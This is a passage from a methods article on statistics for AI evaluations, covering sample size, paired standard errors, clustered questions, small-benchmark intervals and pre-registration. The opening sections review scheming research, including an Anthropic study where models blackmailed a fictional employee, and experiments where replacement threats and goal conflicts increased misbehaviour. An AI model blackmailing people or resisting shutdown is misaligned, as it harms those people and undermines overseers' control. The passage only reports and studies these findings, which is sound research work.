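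One reply is that some studies never aimed to measure how common a behaviour is. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a UK AISI researcher, quotes Evan Hubinger, a co-author of an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. Hubinger describes its goal as "just to show an existence proof". The post separates three claims:

- current safety training reliably prevents egregious misbehaviour
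- it does not
- it does not, and the cause is the one that theorists of misalignment predicted, such as a tendency to resist shutdown because being switched off would defeat almost any goal

A single clear case of blackmail refutes the first claim without a control group, if everyone agrees the behaviour was egregious. It cannot distinguish the second claim from the third, and the third matters most for how difficult alignment will be. So the reply succeeds for studies that state the first claim as their target and draw no conclusions about the other two.

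Others reply that catastrophic risks justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this argument and say that the stakes should not change how anyone reads the data. Gupta and colleagues more usefully distinguish acting on uncertain evidence, which can be right, from describing it as settled. They think showing that a model can misbehave is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation. They also accept words like "deception" as shorthand if each study defines them in terms of something observable.

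Some later studies have met much of the criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues cite it as an influence and pre-registered their work. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, and varied 12 features of each setting, independently where possible. Six features were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were not, such as the date. They predicted the direction of many of the effects in advance. Goal conflicts and explicit goals increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases with a significant effect.

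Järviniemi and colleagues also dealt with a problem that the invented shutdown study would face. Their first scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. If researchers make such adjustments only with the threat present, they will tend to select scenarios that produced misbehaviour in that condition by chance. Removing the threat will then seem to reduce misbehaviour, even if the threat had no effect. To avoid this bias, the team tested its adjustments on random combinations of features.

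The researchers did not specify a result that would count against their main idea. Strategic features accounted for about half of the behaviour that their statistical model could explain, and they say it is unclear whether half is high or low. A sharper test examined whether models misbehave more when misbehaving would achieve something. This factor made little difference, which the researchers read as some evidence against the view that models act for the sake of consequences, though they warn that the models may not have noticed the cue. They conclude that their work gives no direct evidence on the deeper theories.

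*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started from one real security incident and followed it with controlled variations across several models, which is the right way to use an anecdote. The wider field has changed less. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) still lists a lack of hypotheses among the limitations of scheming research, and Gupta and colleagues found that experiments often lack controls for simpler explanations.

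Gupta and colleagues ran one such control for studies of "emergent misalignment", which train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples and find that it misbehaves more broadly. They trained a model on odd but harmless material instead, and their judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned in one case and 4.52% in another. If a study used the same model and judge and reported 5% after harmful training, its result would be no higher than this baseline. By late 2026, the best studies had adequate controls and sample sizes, but hardly any tested a theory that their results could have refuted.

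### Forecasts by outsiders

People outside a study can also predict its result. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results were known, each respondent predicted what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

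| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, but the evidence that they are better at this is weak. Tests comparing them with the experts gave p-values of 0.73 for the internet-only group and 0.24 for the AI group. Tests comparing virologists with everyone else gave 0.18 and 0.065. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept their order in more than 75% of resamples. They call the order robust, but that is too strong if it changed in close to a quarter of them.

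All 77 people were also forecasting a single trial, so a group that habitually guesses low would look skilful whenever novices do badly. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists were the least accurate on the success rates, but their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Success did not rise at all, so the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the effect of AI.

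Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change.

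Unlike a hypothesis alone, forecasts show whether a result is surprising and to whom. The trial had 153 participants, about half in each group. A 95% Wilson interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes the median forecast of every group in the table. For the internet-only group, it runs from about 3% to 14%, which excludes the virologists' 30% but includes the superforecasters' 8% and the overall median of 12%. So the internet-only novices' poor performance surprised mainly virologists, while the AI group's surprised nearly everyone. Reporting only that the difference between the groups was not significant would leave out both facts. Participants can also make forecasts, as when programmers predict how much AI will speed up their own work.

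### Scoring predictions of model behaviour

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing how well developers can predict what their models will do. A regulator would create new tasks related to a developer's evaluations of a new model. The developer would see a detailed description of these tasks and, without running the model on them, predict whether it would succeed at each one. The regulator would then run the tasks and compare the results with the predictions. If the developer did little better than chance, it would have shown a poor understanding of how its evaluation results generalise, and the regulator could demand more testing or delay the release.

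Chance is hard to define. Chan gives 50% as the benchmark for yes-or-no questions, but if the model fails nine tasks in ten, a developer who always predicts failure will score 90%. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it, and this handles the problem better.

Probabilities would also be more informative than yes-or-no answers. One standard way to score them, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A developer who gives a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

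Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the trouble, because a developer who doubts its evaluations could run more of them. Everybody might also predict badly, in which case scoring individual developers would add little. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Chan suggests judging developers' reasoning as well as their predictions.

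*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* applies the same idea to research. It proposes comparing rival accounts of why models misbehave by how well they predict behaviour in settings that none of their authors has seen. This would give the theories behind scheming research a test they could fail, which they have mostly lacked.

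## Deciding how much data the evaluation needs

Once evaluators have chosen the smallest effect of interest, they can calculate how many questions they need to detect it. That number depends on how noisy the comparison will be, so the calculation begins with the standard error. In 2024, Miller was the first to state the formulas in full for language models. Other researchers have since measured quantities that Miller had to assume and found conditions in which the formulas fail.

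Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 questions once, and every answer is either right or wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 355 | 35 |
| A wrong | 25 | 85 |

A scores 78% and B scores 76%, a gap of 2 points.

### Standard errors for a score and for a gap

The formula √(s(1 − s)/n) gives standard errors of 1.85 points for A's score and 1.91 for B's. It applies only to questions marked right or wrong. For questions with partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller points out that Llama 3's developers used the right-or-wrong formula for both kinds of score, which tends to make the confidence intervals for partial-credit scores too wide.

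If A and B had answered different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.85² + 1.91²), or 2.66 points, and the 95% interval would run from −3.2 to +7.2. Because they answered the same questions, the evaluator can do better with a paired analysis. Each question counts as +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise, and the gap is the average of these differences. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions and the gap is g, its standard error is

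√((d − g²)/n).

Here d is 0.12 (60 of 500) and g is 0.02, so the standard error is 1.55 points. The interval runs from −1.0 to +5.0 points, and the p-value is about 0.20.

The gain from pairing grows with the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.66 in this example. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. At 0.3, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, still smaller than without pairing.

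A paired analysis requires each model's result on each question, but developers often publish only the totals. An evaluator can then roughly estimate the paired standard error of a gap from the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the two are usually close, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. In the example, this rule of thumb gives 1.85 points, somewhat above the true 1.55 but much closer than 2.66. Wang tested it only on benchmarks that score answers for correctness, and did not adjust for related questions.

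### Questions that come in groups

The standard error needs correcting when questions are related, such as several about one passage of text or several bugs in one software project. In Miller's correction, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from each question's difference and adds up the remainders within each group. The evaluator then squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n, the number of questions. When the same model tends to do better on the questions in a group, their remainders add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

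The correction can be large. The MGSM benchmark has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models' scores on it, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88. The 2,500 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

To plan an evaluation, evaluators can use a simpler formula from survey research called the design effect:

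1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. The number of questions needed grows by this factor, and the standard error by its square root. Suppose the 500 questions came from 100 passages, five to a passage, and ρ was 0.2. The design effect would be 1.8, the standard error would rise from 1.55 to 2.07 points, and the interval would run from −2.1 to +6.1. When comparing models, evaluators should estimate ρ from the differences between them, because pairing already removes any difficulty that a passage causes both models equally.

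Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well such predictions work on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a maths problem from each template. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The design effect predicted that concentrating the problems in fewer templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the actual factor on held-out data was 3.5. A version that accounted for the limited pool of templates was almost exactly right.

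Miller's correction needs a reasonable number of groups, since two or three provide little information about how much groups vary. Qiu tried a similar method, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups to see how much the score changes. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, that figure fell to 53% when 40 tasks came from only two projects.

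Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98%, but coverage was as low as 76% for scores that count a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

### Running each question more than once

The noise in a comparison has two sources: some questions favour one model, and each model's answers vary between runs. If both models answer every question K times and the evaluator averages the results for each question, the standard error of the gap is

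√((ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K)/n).

ω² is the variance across questions of the true average difference between the models, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of each model's answers to the same question, averaged over questions. More runs per question reduce only the contribution of σ²_A and σ²_B.

In the 500-question example, the two parts add up to 0.1196, but one run of each model is not enough to tell how large each part is. Miller gave the formula but no measurements of the split. Wang later measured it across many benchmarks and found that variation between runs was usually the larger part. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, variation between runs typically made up more than four fifths of the variance.

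If we assume, more cautiously, that variation between runs makes up two thirds of the variance in the example, five runs of each model would reduce the standard error from 1.55 to 1.06 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 0.89. On multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator can get the benefit of unlimited runs without repeated runs by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score.

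Miller advises against trying to remove variation between runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test might be spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and half wrong every time. The total variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now lies between questions, where repeated runs cannot reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, where variation between runs dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

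### Minimum detectable effect and sample size

A gap is significant at the 0.05 level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 times the standard error, or 4.3 points in the example. If the true gap is 2 points, the 500 questions give only 25% power to detect it.

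To find the required sample size, the evaluator turns the formula round:

n = 7.85 × V/δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 (before rounding), V is the variance of the difference on one question, and δ is the effect to detect. With V = 0.1196 and δ = 0.02, n is about 2,350. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of questions.

| Design | Standard error with 500 questions | Minimum detectable effect | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
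|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 2.66 | 7.5 | 6,950 for each model |
| Same questions, one run | 1.55 | 4.3 | 2,350 |
| Same questions, five to a passage (ρ = 0.2) | 2.07 | 5.8 | 4,220 |
| Same questions, five runs | 1.06 | 3.0 | 1,100 |
| Same questions, unlimited runs | 0.89 | 2.5 | 780 |

Running each question five times reduces the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gap from about 2,350 to about 1,100, but increases the number of answers each model must produce from about 2,350 to about 5,500. Repetition makes sense when experts have to write the questions, but adding questions is better when they are cheap to produce. Under these assumptions, no amount of repetition would give the 500-question benchmark 80% power to detect a 2-point gap.

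Miller's worked example has an error in the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap between two models. Each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5, so the variance of the difference should be 1/12. Miller uses 1/9 and gets 969 questions, but the correct figure is about 730. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still not too cautious, because the example also assumes no variation between runs. With the variation that Miller assumes elsewhere and one run per question, the requirement rises to about 3,600.

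Wang shows how much the design of a comparison matters on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions. When a model scores about 50%, an unpaired comparison needs an observed gap of 11 points to reach significance. A paired comparison needs 8, and one that also averages over many runs needs 2 to 4. These are thresholds for significance, so the true gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large for 80% power.

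Even when the size of a dataset is fixed, reporting the minimum detectable effect lets readers see how large an effect the study could have missed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models don't mention, reports it for a range of sample sizes. The study detected biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points using 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The smallest appeared in the larger samples or under less strict thresholds, so the other experiments could have missed biases of that size.

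### Small benchmarks

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal distribution. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows that distribution closely, but the average of a few right-or-wrong scores does not. The standard error is also unreliable on a small test, because the evaluator estimates it from the same few answers.

A model with a true accuracy of 95% will get every question right on a 20-question test 36% of the time. The normal interval then has zero width at 100%, so it misses the true accuracy. It also misses on the rare occasions when the model does unusually badly, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only 64% of the time.

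The Wilson interval manages 92% in the same situation. Its formula is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. This moves the centre of the interval towards 50%. On a large test it makes little difference. For A's 78% on 500 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 74.2% to 81.4% and the normal one from 74.4% to 81.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. Replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution, the usual remedy for small samples, gave intervals for the difference between two models' scores that could be more than 100 points wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval for a single score, and Bayesian intervals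 for comparisons and grouped questions.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because they draw the true accuracies from the same prior that those methods assume. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide on small tests, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal intervals.

For paired comparisons, later work points to a simpler method, the Bonett–Price interval. It uses the normal formula after adding two imaginary questions, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods on simulated data and on samples from real benchmarks, with 15 to 100 questions. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and was much faster to compute.

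That small change can reverse a conclusion. Suppose models A and B answer the same 50 questions and disagree on four, and A is right on all four. The normal interval for the gap runs from +0.5 to +15.5 points, so the gap is significant because the interval excludes zero. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to +16.7, which includes zero. The mid-p version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo recommends, considers only the four disagreements and gives a p-value of 0.06.

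The normal interval would also exclude zero if the models had disagreed on four of 500 questions, with A winning all four. A large benchmark therefore doesn't make the normal interval reliable when the models rarely disagree. In the running example they disagree on 60 questions, and the Bonett–Price interval of −1.1 to +5.1 is almost identical to the normal one.

| Quantity on a small benchmark | Suitable interval |
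|---|---|
| One model's score | Wilson, or a Bayesian credible interval |
| Gap between models on different questions | Bayesian credible interval, or one built from two Wilson intervals |
| Gap between models on the same questions | Bonett–Price |
| Score on questions from a few groups | Bayesian model of the groups, or an interval widened using ρ from earlier results |

### These questions or questions like them

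The right standard error also depends on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy (on these exact questions) or generalized accuracy (on questions like them). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) explains how to estimate each. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no noise, so ω² drops out of the formula and only variation between runs remains.

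Suppose A and B each answer the 500 questions five times and the average gap is still 2 points. If the variance is split as before, the two standard errors lead to different conclusions.

| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on these 500 questions | 0.56 | +0.9 to +3.1 |
| A is better on questions like these | 1.06 | −0.1 to +4.1 |

Both intervals are correct, but the evaluator has to say which claim the reported interval supports. Using the wrong one can make the uncertainty look too large or too small. NIST warns that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores over √n, gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Wang describes the opposite mistake, in which benchmark makers run the whole test several times and use the spread of the total scores as their only measure of uncertainty. That spread leaves out the variation from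 the choice of questions, so it is too small for any claim about a model's general ability.

Keller and colleagues also propose analysing benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models. The simplest such model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. It accounts for questions that are not in the benchmark by treating the difficulties as random draws from a wider population.

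The team applied this method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties, and the intervals are reliable only if those assumptions roughly hold. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. Arawjo considers statistical models of this kind hard to fit to small samples. For a single comparison between two AI models, the paired formula is simpler and assumes less.

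Mixed-effects models are more clearly useful for finding where the noise comes from. In the 22 language models' results on GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest, and the question writers' difficulty labels were weak predictors of which questions the models would fail.

A group of the models also averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Their answers to each word problem about tables of data were relatively consistent, but some problems were much harder than others. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their answers were less consistent and the questions were closer in difficulty. An evaluator who wanted more precise scores would gain more from adding questions to the first task and from repeating runs of the second.

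### How power calculations go wrong

The formulas require numbers that evaluators do not know before they run the evaluation, and a poor guess can make the planned sample size badly wrong. In a paired comparison, the most important unknown is how often the models will disagree. Suppose a pilot study of 100 questions finds 12 disagreements. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 20%, so the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gap could be from about 1,400 to 3,900. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly advises adding a margin for the pilot's own uncertainty. Planning for 2,350 questions, based on the pilot's 12% estimate, would leave about an even chance of having too few.

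A wrong guess about the baseline rate matters more when the outcome is rare. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard halves the rate of harmful answers. If the rate without it is 8%, the test needs about 550 prompts for each version of the model. If the rate is actually 1%, the test needs about 4,670 for each, and 550 would give only about 16% power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight widely used safety tests to detect a halving. With a baseline of 8%, half of them had adequate power. With a baseline of 1%, which the study considers realistic for frontier models, none reached 80%, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 19%. (A later section covers the easier task of putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate.) The planners of the laboratory trial with novices also relied on a mistaken baseline.

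Evaluators can also overestimate the effect, often because they take it from an earlier study. Suppose many teams each compare A and B on a fresh set of 500 questions, and the true gap is 2 points. Only estimates above 3 points will be significant, and they will average about 4 points, twice the true gap. A team that reads only the significant results and plans to detect a 4-point gap will decide that it needs 580 questions, but its power to detect the true gap will be 29%. Planning around the smallest effect of interest avoids this problem because that number depends on the decision, not on earlier results.

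Another mistake is to count repeated runs as independent questions. An evaluator who runs both models five times on the 500 questions has 2,500 pairs of answers, apparently more than the 2,350 needed. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of 0.69 points, but the correct figure for generalized accuracy is 1.06. If the models were equally accurate, this evaluator would find a significant difference about 20% of the time instead of 5%. A correct analysis of the same data would have 47% power to detect a 2-point gap.

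Scores from an AI judge cause a related problem. The judge can be biased in favour of one model's answers, and adding more questions only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Researchers often defend such scores by showing that the judge agrees well with human raters. But in Arawjo's simulations with five-point rating scales, for most measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

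Arawjo recommends having people score a random sample of the answers and using their scores to estimate and correct the judge's bias. If N answers have judge scores and L of them also have human scores, the judge multiplies the value of the human scores by roughly

1/(1 − r²(1 − L/N)),

where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. With 500 answers, 100 human scores and an r² of 0.4, the factor is 1.47. The evaluator should therefore plan as if there were about 147 human scores, even though the spreadsheet has 500 rows.

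## Fixing the analysis in advance

Evaluators who have a prediction and a sample size still have to decide how to run the models and score the answers. Several options are usually defensible, and they can give different results. Suppose model A refuses 100 of 500 questions and gets 320 of the other 400 right, while model B refuses none and gets 350 right. If the evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, A scores 64% and B scores 70%. If they leave refusals out, A scores 80% and B still scores 70%.

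The first rule suits a question about how useful the models are, and the second suits a question about what they know. But an evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the scores can make either model win. P-hacking means trying different analyses or set-ups until one gives a significant result, and reporting that one. People often do it without realising, because each choice seems reasonable when they make it.

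### Choices that belong in the plan

| Choice | How it can change the result | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name | Exact identifier and dates of access |
| Prompt | Small changes in wording or format can shift the answers | Full text, including the system prompt and any examples |
| Sampling settings | Temperature affects how much answers vary and can affect refusals | All settings, and the number of runs per task |
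| Token and tool budget | Extra room to reason can favour one condition | The same limits for every condition |
| Retries | If an agent solves each task 60% of the time, one retry after each failure raises its score to 84% | Which failures earn a retry, and how many |
| Parsing | A strict rule marks correct answers in the wrong format as errors | The rule, tested on pilot answers |
| Refusals | The ranking of two models can reverse, as above | Whether refusals count as failures |
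| Judge model | Differently configured judges can score the same answers differently, as Gupta and colleagues found | The judge's version and prompt, and who settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Dropping awkward runs can create a gap or remove one | Criteria that do not depend on the score |
| Stopping rule | Testing after every 100 tasks, up to 500, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 14% | A final sample size, or a test designed for repeated looks |
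| Statistical test | Two valid tests can fall on opposite sides of 0.05 | One test and one threshold |

If each of these 11 choices had just two defensible options, there would be 2,048 ways to run the same evaluation. Vaccaro lists 31 choices in seven groups: selecting the agent, setting up its software environment, writing the prompt, designing the experiment, processing responses, analysing them and reporting the results. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether an agent keeps its memory between trials or how many requests the researchers send at once.

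Researchers who use language models to stand in for survey respondents have the same problem. Crainic, Yee and Koh observe in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* that such studies often don't report the persona, framing and temperature used to generate the responses.

### One experiment run 2,430 ways

Vaccaro showed how much these choices can matter by testing language models for anchoring, which in people is the tendency to make estimates closer to a number they have just seen (the anchor). Anchoring is one of the best-replicated findings about human judgement. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment.

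Each version produced an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the version.

With nine models to choose from and 270 versions of the experiment for each, it also would not have been hard for a researcher to find three models from different developers that showed consistent anchoring, and the result would have sounded robust.

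The full range probably exaggerates the freedom a careful researcher has. Most would average over the five questions, and the distance of the anchor may have a real effect worth reporting separately. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. But the demonstration does show that a result from one version is weak evidence about the others.

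### Why cheap reruns make the problem worse

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually vulnerable to repeated adjustment because they are both cheap and flexible. Cost limits how often researchers can repeat a study of people, but hardly limits experiments on models. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to adjust.

If there is no real effect and a researcher makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 14%. With 100 attempts, it is 99.4%. The chance is lower when attempts reuse the same tasks, because they are not independent, but a researcher with an automated script can easily make thousands.

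Vaccaro considers an objection by Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A related objection is that anyone who doubts a cheap experiment can rerun the published code. Publishing the code is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a pre-registered plan, because rerunning it tests only the version that the researcher chose to publish. A prompt that happened to produce the desired answer may well produce it again, and the code would not show that 40 other prompts had failed. Sceptics can learn more by varying the prompt and the model, but reviewers with deadlines rarely do.

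### Two templates for a plan

Vaccaro's pre-registration template covers most of the choices in the table above. Researchers who use it record every prompt word for word and the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For a model with public weights, they identify the exact file and any compression applied to it. They also record limits on tokens, time and retries. If the model looks up documents, they describe the collection and how the software selects from it.

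The next fields separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses. For each confirmatory analysis, researchers name the outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting the result. If an AI model scores the answers, they give its version and prompt. They also state how they will handle malformed, refused or filtered responses.

Researchers who plan to check whether a finding holds across prompts or models must list all of them beforehand and report every result. Because any single set-up can be criticised as arbitrary, a team can register a whole grid of prompts and models, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

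Some designs have to change during a study, and the template allows this if researchers write the rule for changing them first. In Vaccaro's example, the team runs a pilot, then adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20% or uses harder questions if it is above 90%. In the last fields, researchers say which outputs, data and code they will share and state that they have not begun collecting data.

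*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a broader protocol, designed mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations. A team sets goals, designs the evaluation and writes a project plan. It pre-registers all of this before running anything, and documents any later departures. It can return to an earlier stage, but the record will show any change to the goals made after the analysis began.

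Carro and colleagues are responding partly to the reports that developers publish with new models. They say the largest developers' reports barely explain why they include particular benchmarks, and do not make clear whether the developers ran others without reporting them. They worry that forms completed after an evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable. They apply their protocol to six varied cases, which is evidence that teams can use it but not that it makes results more reliable. Vaccaro's template is more useful for deciding what to write about a language model, and PREP-Eval is more useful for organising the project.

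### Multiple comparisons and the primary outcome

A plan can fix every setting and still allow too many tests, as in the earlier comparison of two agents across 20 task categories. With m independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. The table shows how much harder for tests that each had 80% power before the correction. Its last row covers models A and B from the previous section, where detecting a 2-point gap on shared questions took about 2,350 questions.

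| | 1 test | 10 tests | 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive without correction | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Bonferroni threshold | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Power of each test after correction | 80% | 50% | 39% |
| Questions needed to restore 80% power | 2,350 | 3,980 | 4,620 |

The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.40. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all of them, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The only good reason to prefer Bonferroni for testing is that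 it is easier to explain. Holm adds the most power when several effects are real, and little when only one is.

Both corrections work whether or not the tests are independent, but they are stricter than necessary when the outcomes are correlated. For example, ten measures of whether a model helps people plan an attack tend to rise and fall together. If the evaluators want to know whether the model helps overall, they can combine the measures into one score and test it once. In a safety evaluation, a needless correction can hide a danger. A later section describes a dispute in which OpenAI's use of Bonferroni drew this complaint.

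Naming one primary outcome avoids most of the loss of power. The evaluators test it at the full 0.05 level, with 80% power. If it is significant, they test the other nine outcomes with a Holm correction. The chance of any false positive across all ten is still at most 5%. If the primary outcome has no real effect, a false positive requires the primary test to come out significant, which has at most a 5% chance. If the effect is real, only the other nine can produce a false positive, and the Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. The other nine results are exploratory if the primary outcome is not significant. Evaluators should therefore choose the outcome that matters most for the decision, even if another looks more likely to be significant.

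A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the evaluators count every test they ran. Suppose they run 25 independent tests, keep the five with the smallest p-values and apply a Bonferroni correction for five tests at the 5% significance level. If there are no real effects, they still have a 22% chance of reporting at least one false positive.

### Pilots and room for exploration

Evaluators nearly always need a pilot, because the first prompt is often unclear and the first tasks are often too easy. Piloting is legitimate, but it can bias the result. Suppose a developer tries 15 prompts on 50 tasks each, and the model's true solve rate is 60% with every prompt. The best prompt will score about 72% on average, by chance. If the developer includes those 50 tasks in the final results, the reported solve rate will tend to be too high.

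Running the chosen prompt on fresh tasks removes the luck, but it does not help if the prompts really differ and the developer has picked the only one that produces the effect. The result would then be accurate for that prompt but misleading about the model. Readers can judge this only if they know what the pilot involved. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The number of pilot runs and the results for each prompt would also be useful.

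A researcher could lie about all this, or try many versions and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro accepts that no template can prevent this, but argues that making a false statement on a dated record is riskier for the researcher than saying nothing, particularly if they must also share raw outputs.

Evaluators with a strict plan can still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, though others worry that such plans will discourage the unplanned exploration that has led to some of the field's best findings. Evaluators can also hold back some of the data to test what they find. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, let AI agents search for better ways of combining economic forecasts, then evaluated the results on data set aside until the search was over. An evaluator with 500 benchmark questions could similarly explore on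 250 and test on the rest. The final test would be less sensitive, with the minimum detectable effect for models A and B rising from 4.3 to 6.1 points. The evaluator must also use the held-back questions only once, because a second attempt would make them exploratory data too.

### When AI agents do the analysis

Researchers increasingly give the analysis to coding agents, which can write and run code without supervision and try dozens of analyses in the time a person takes to try one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

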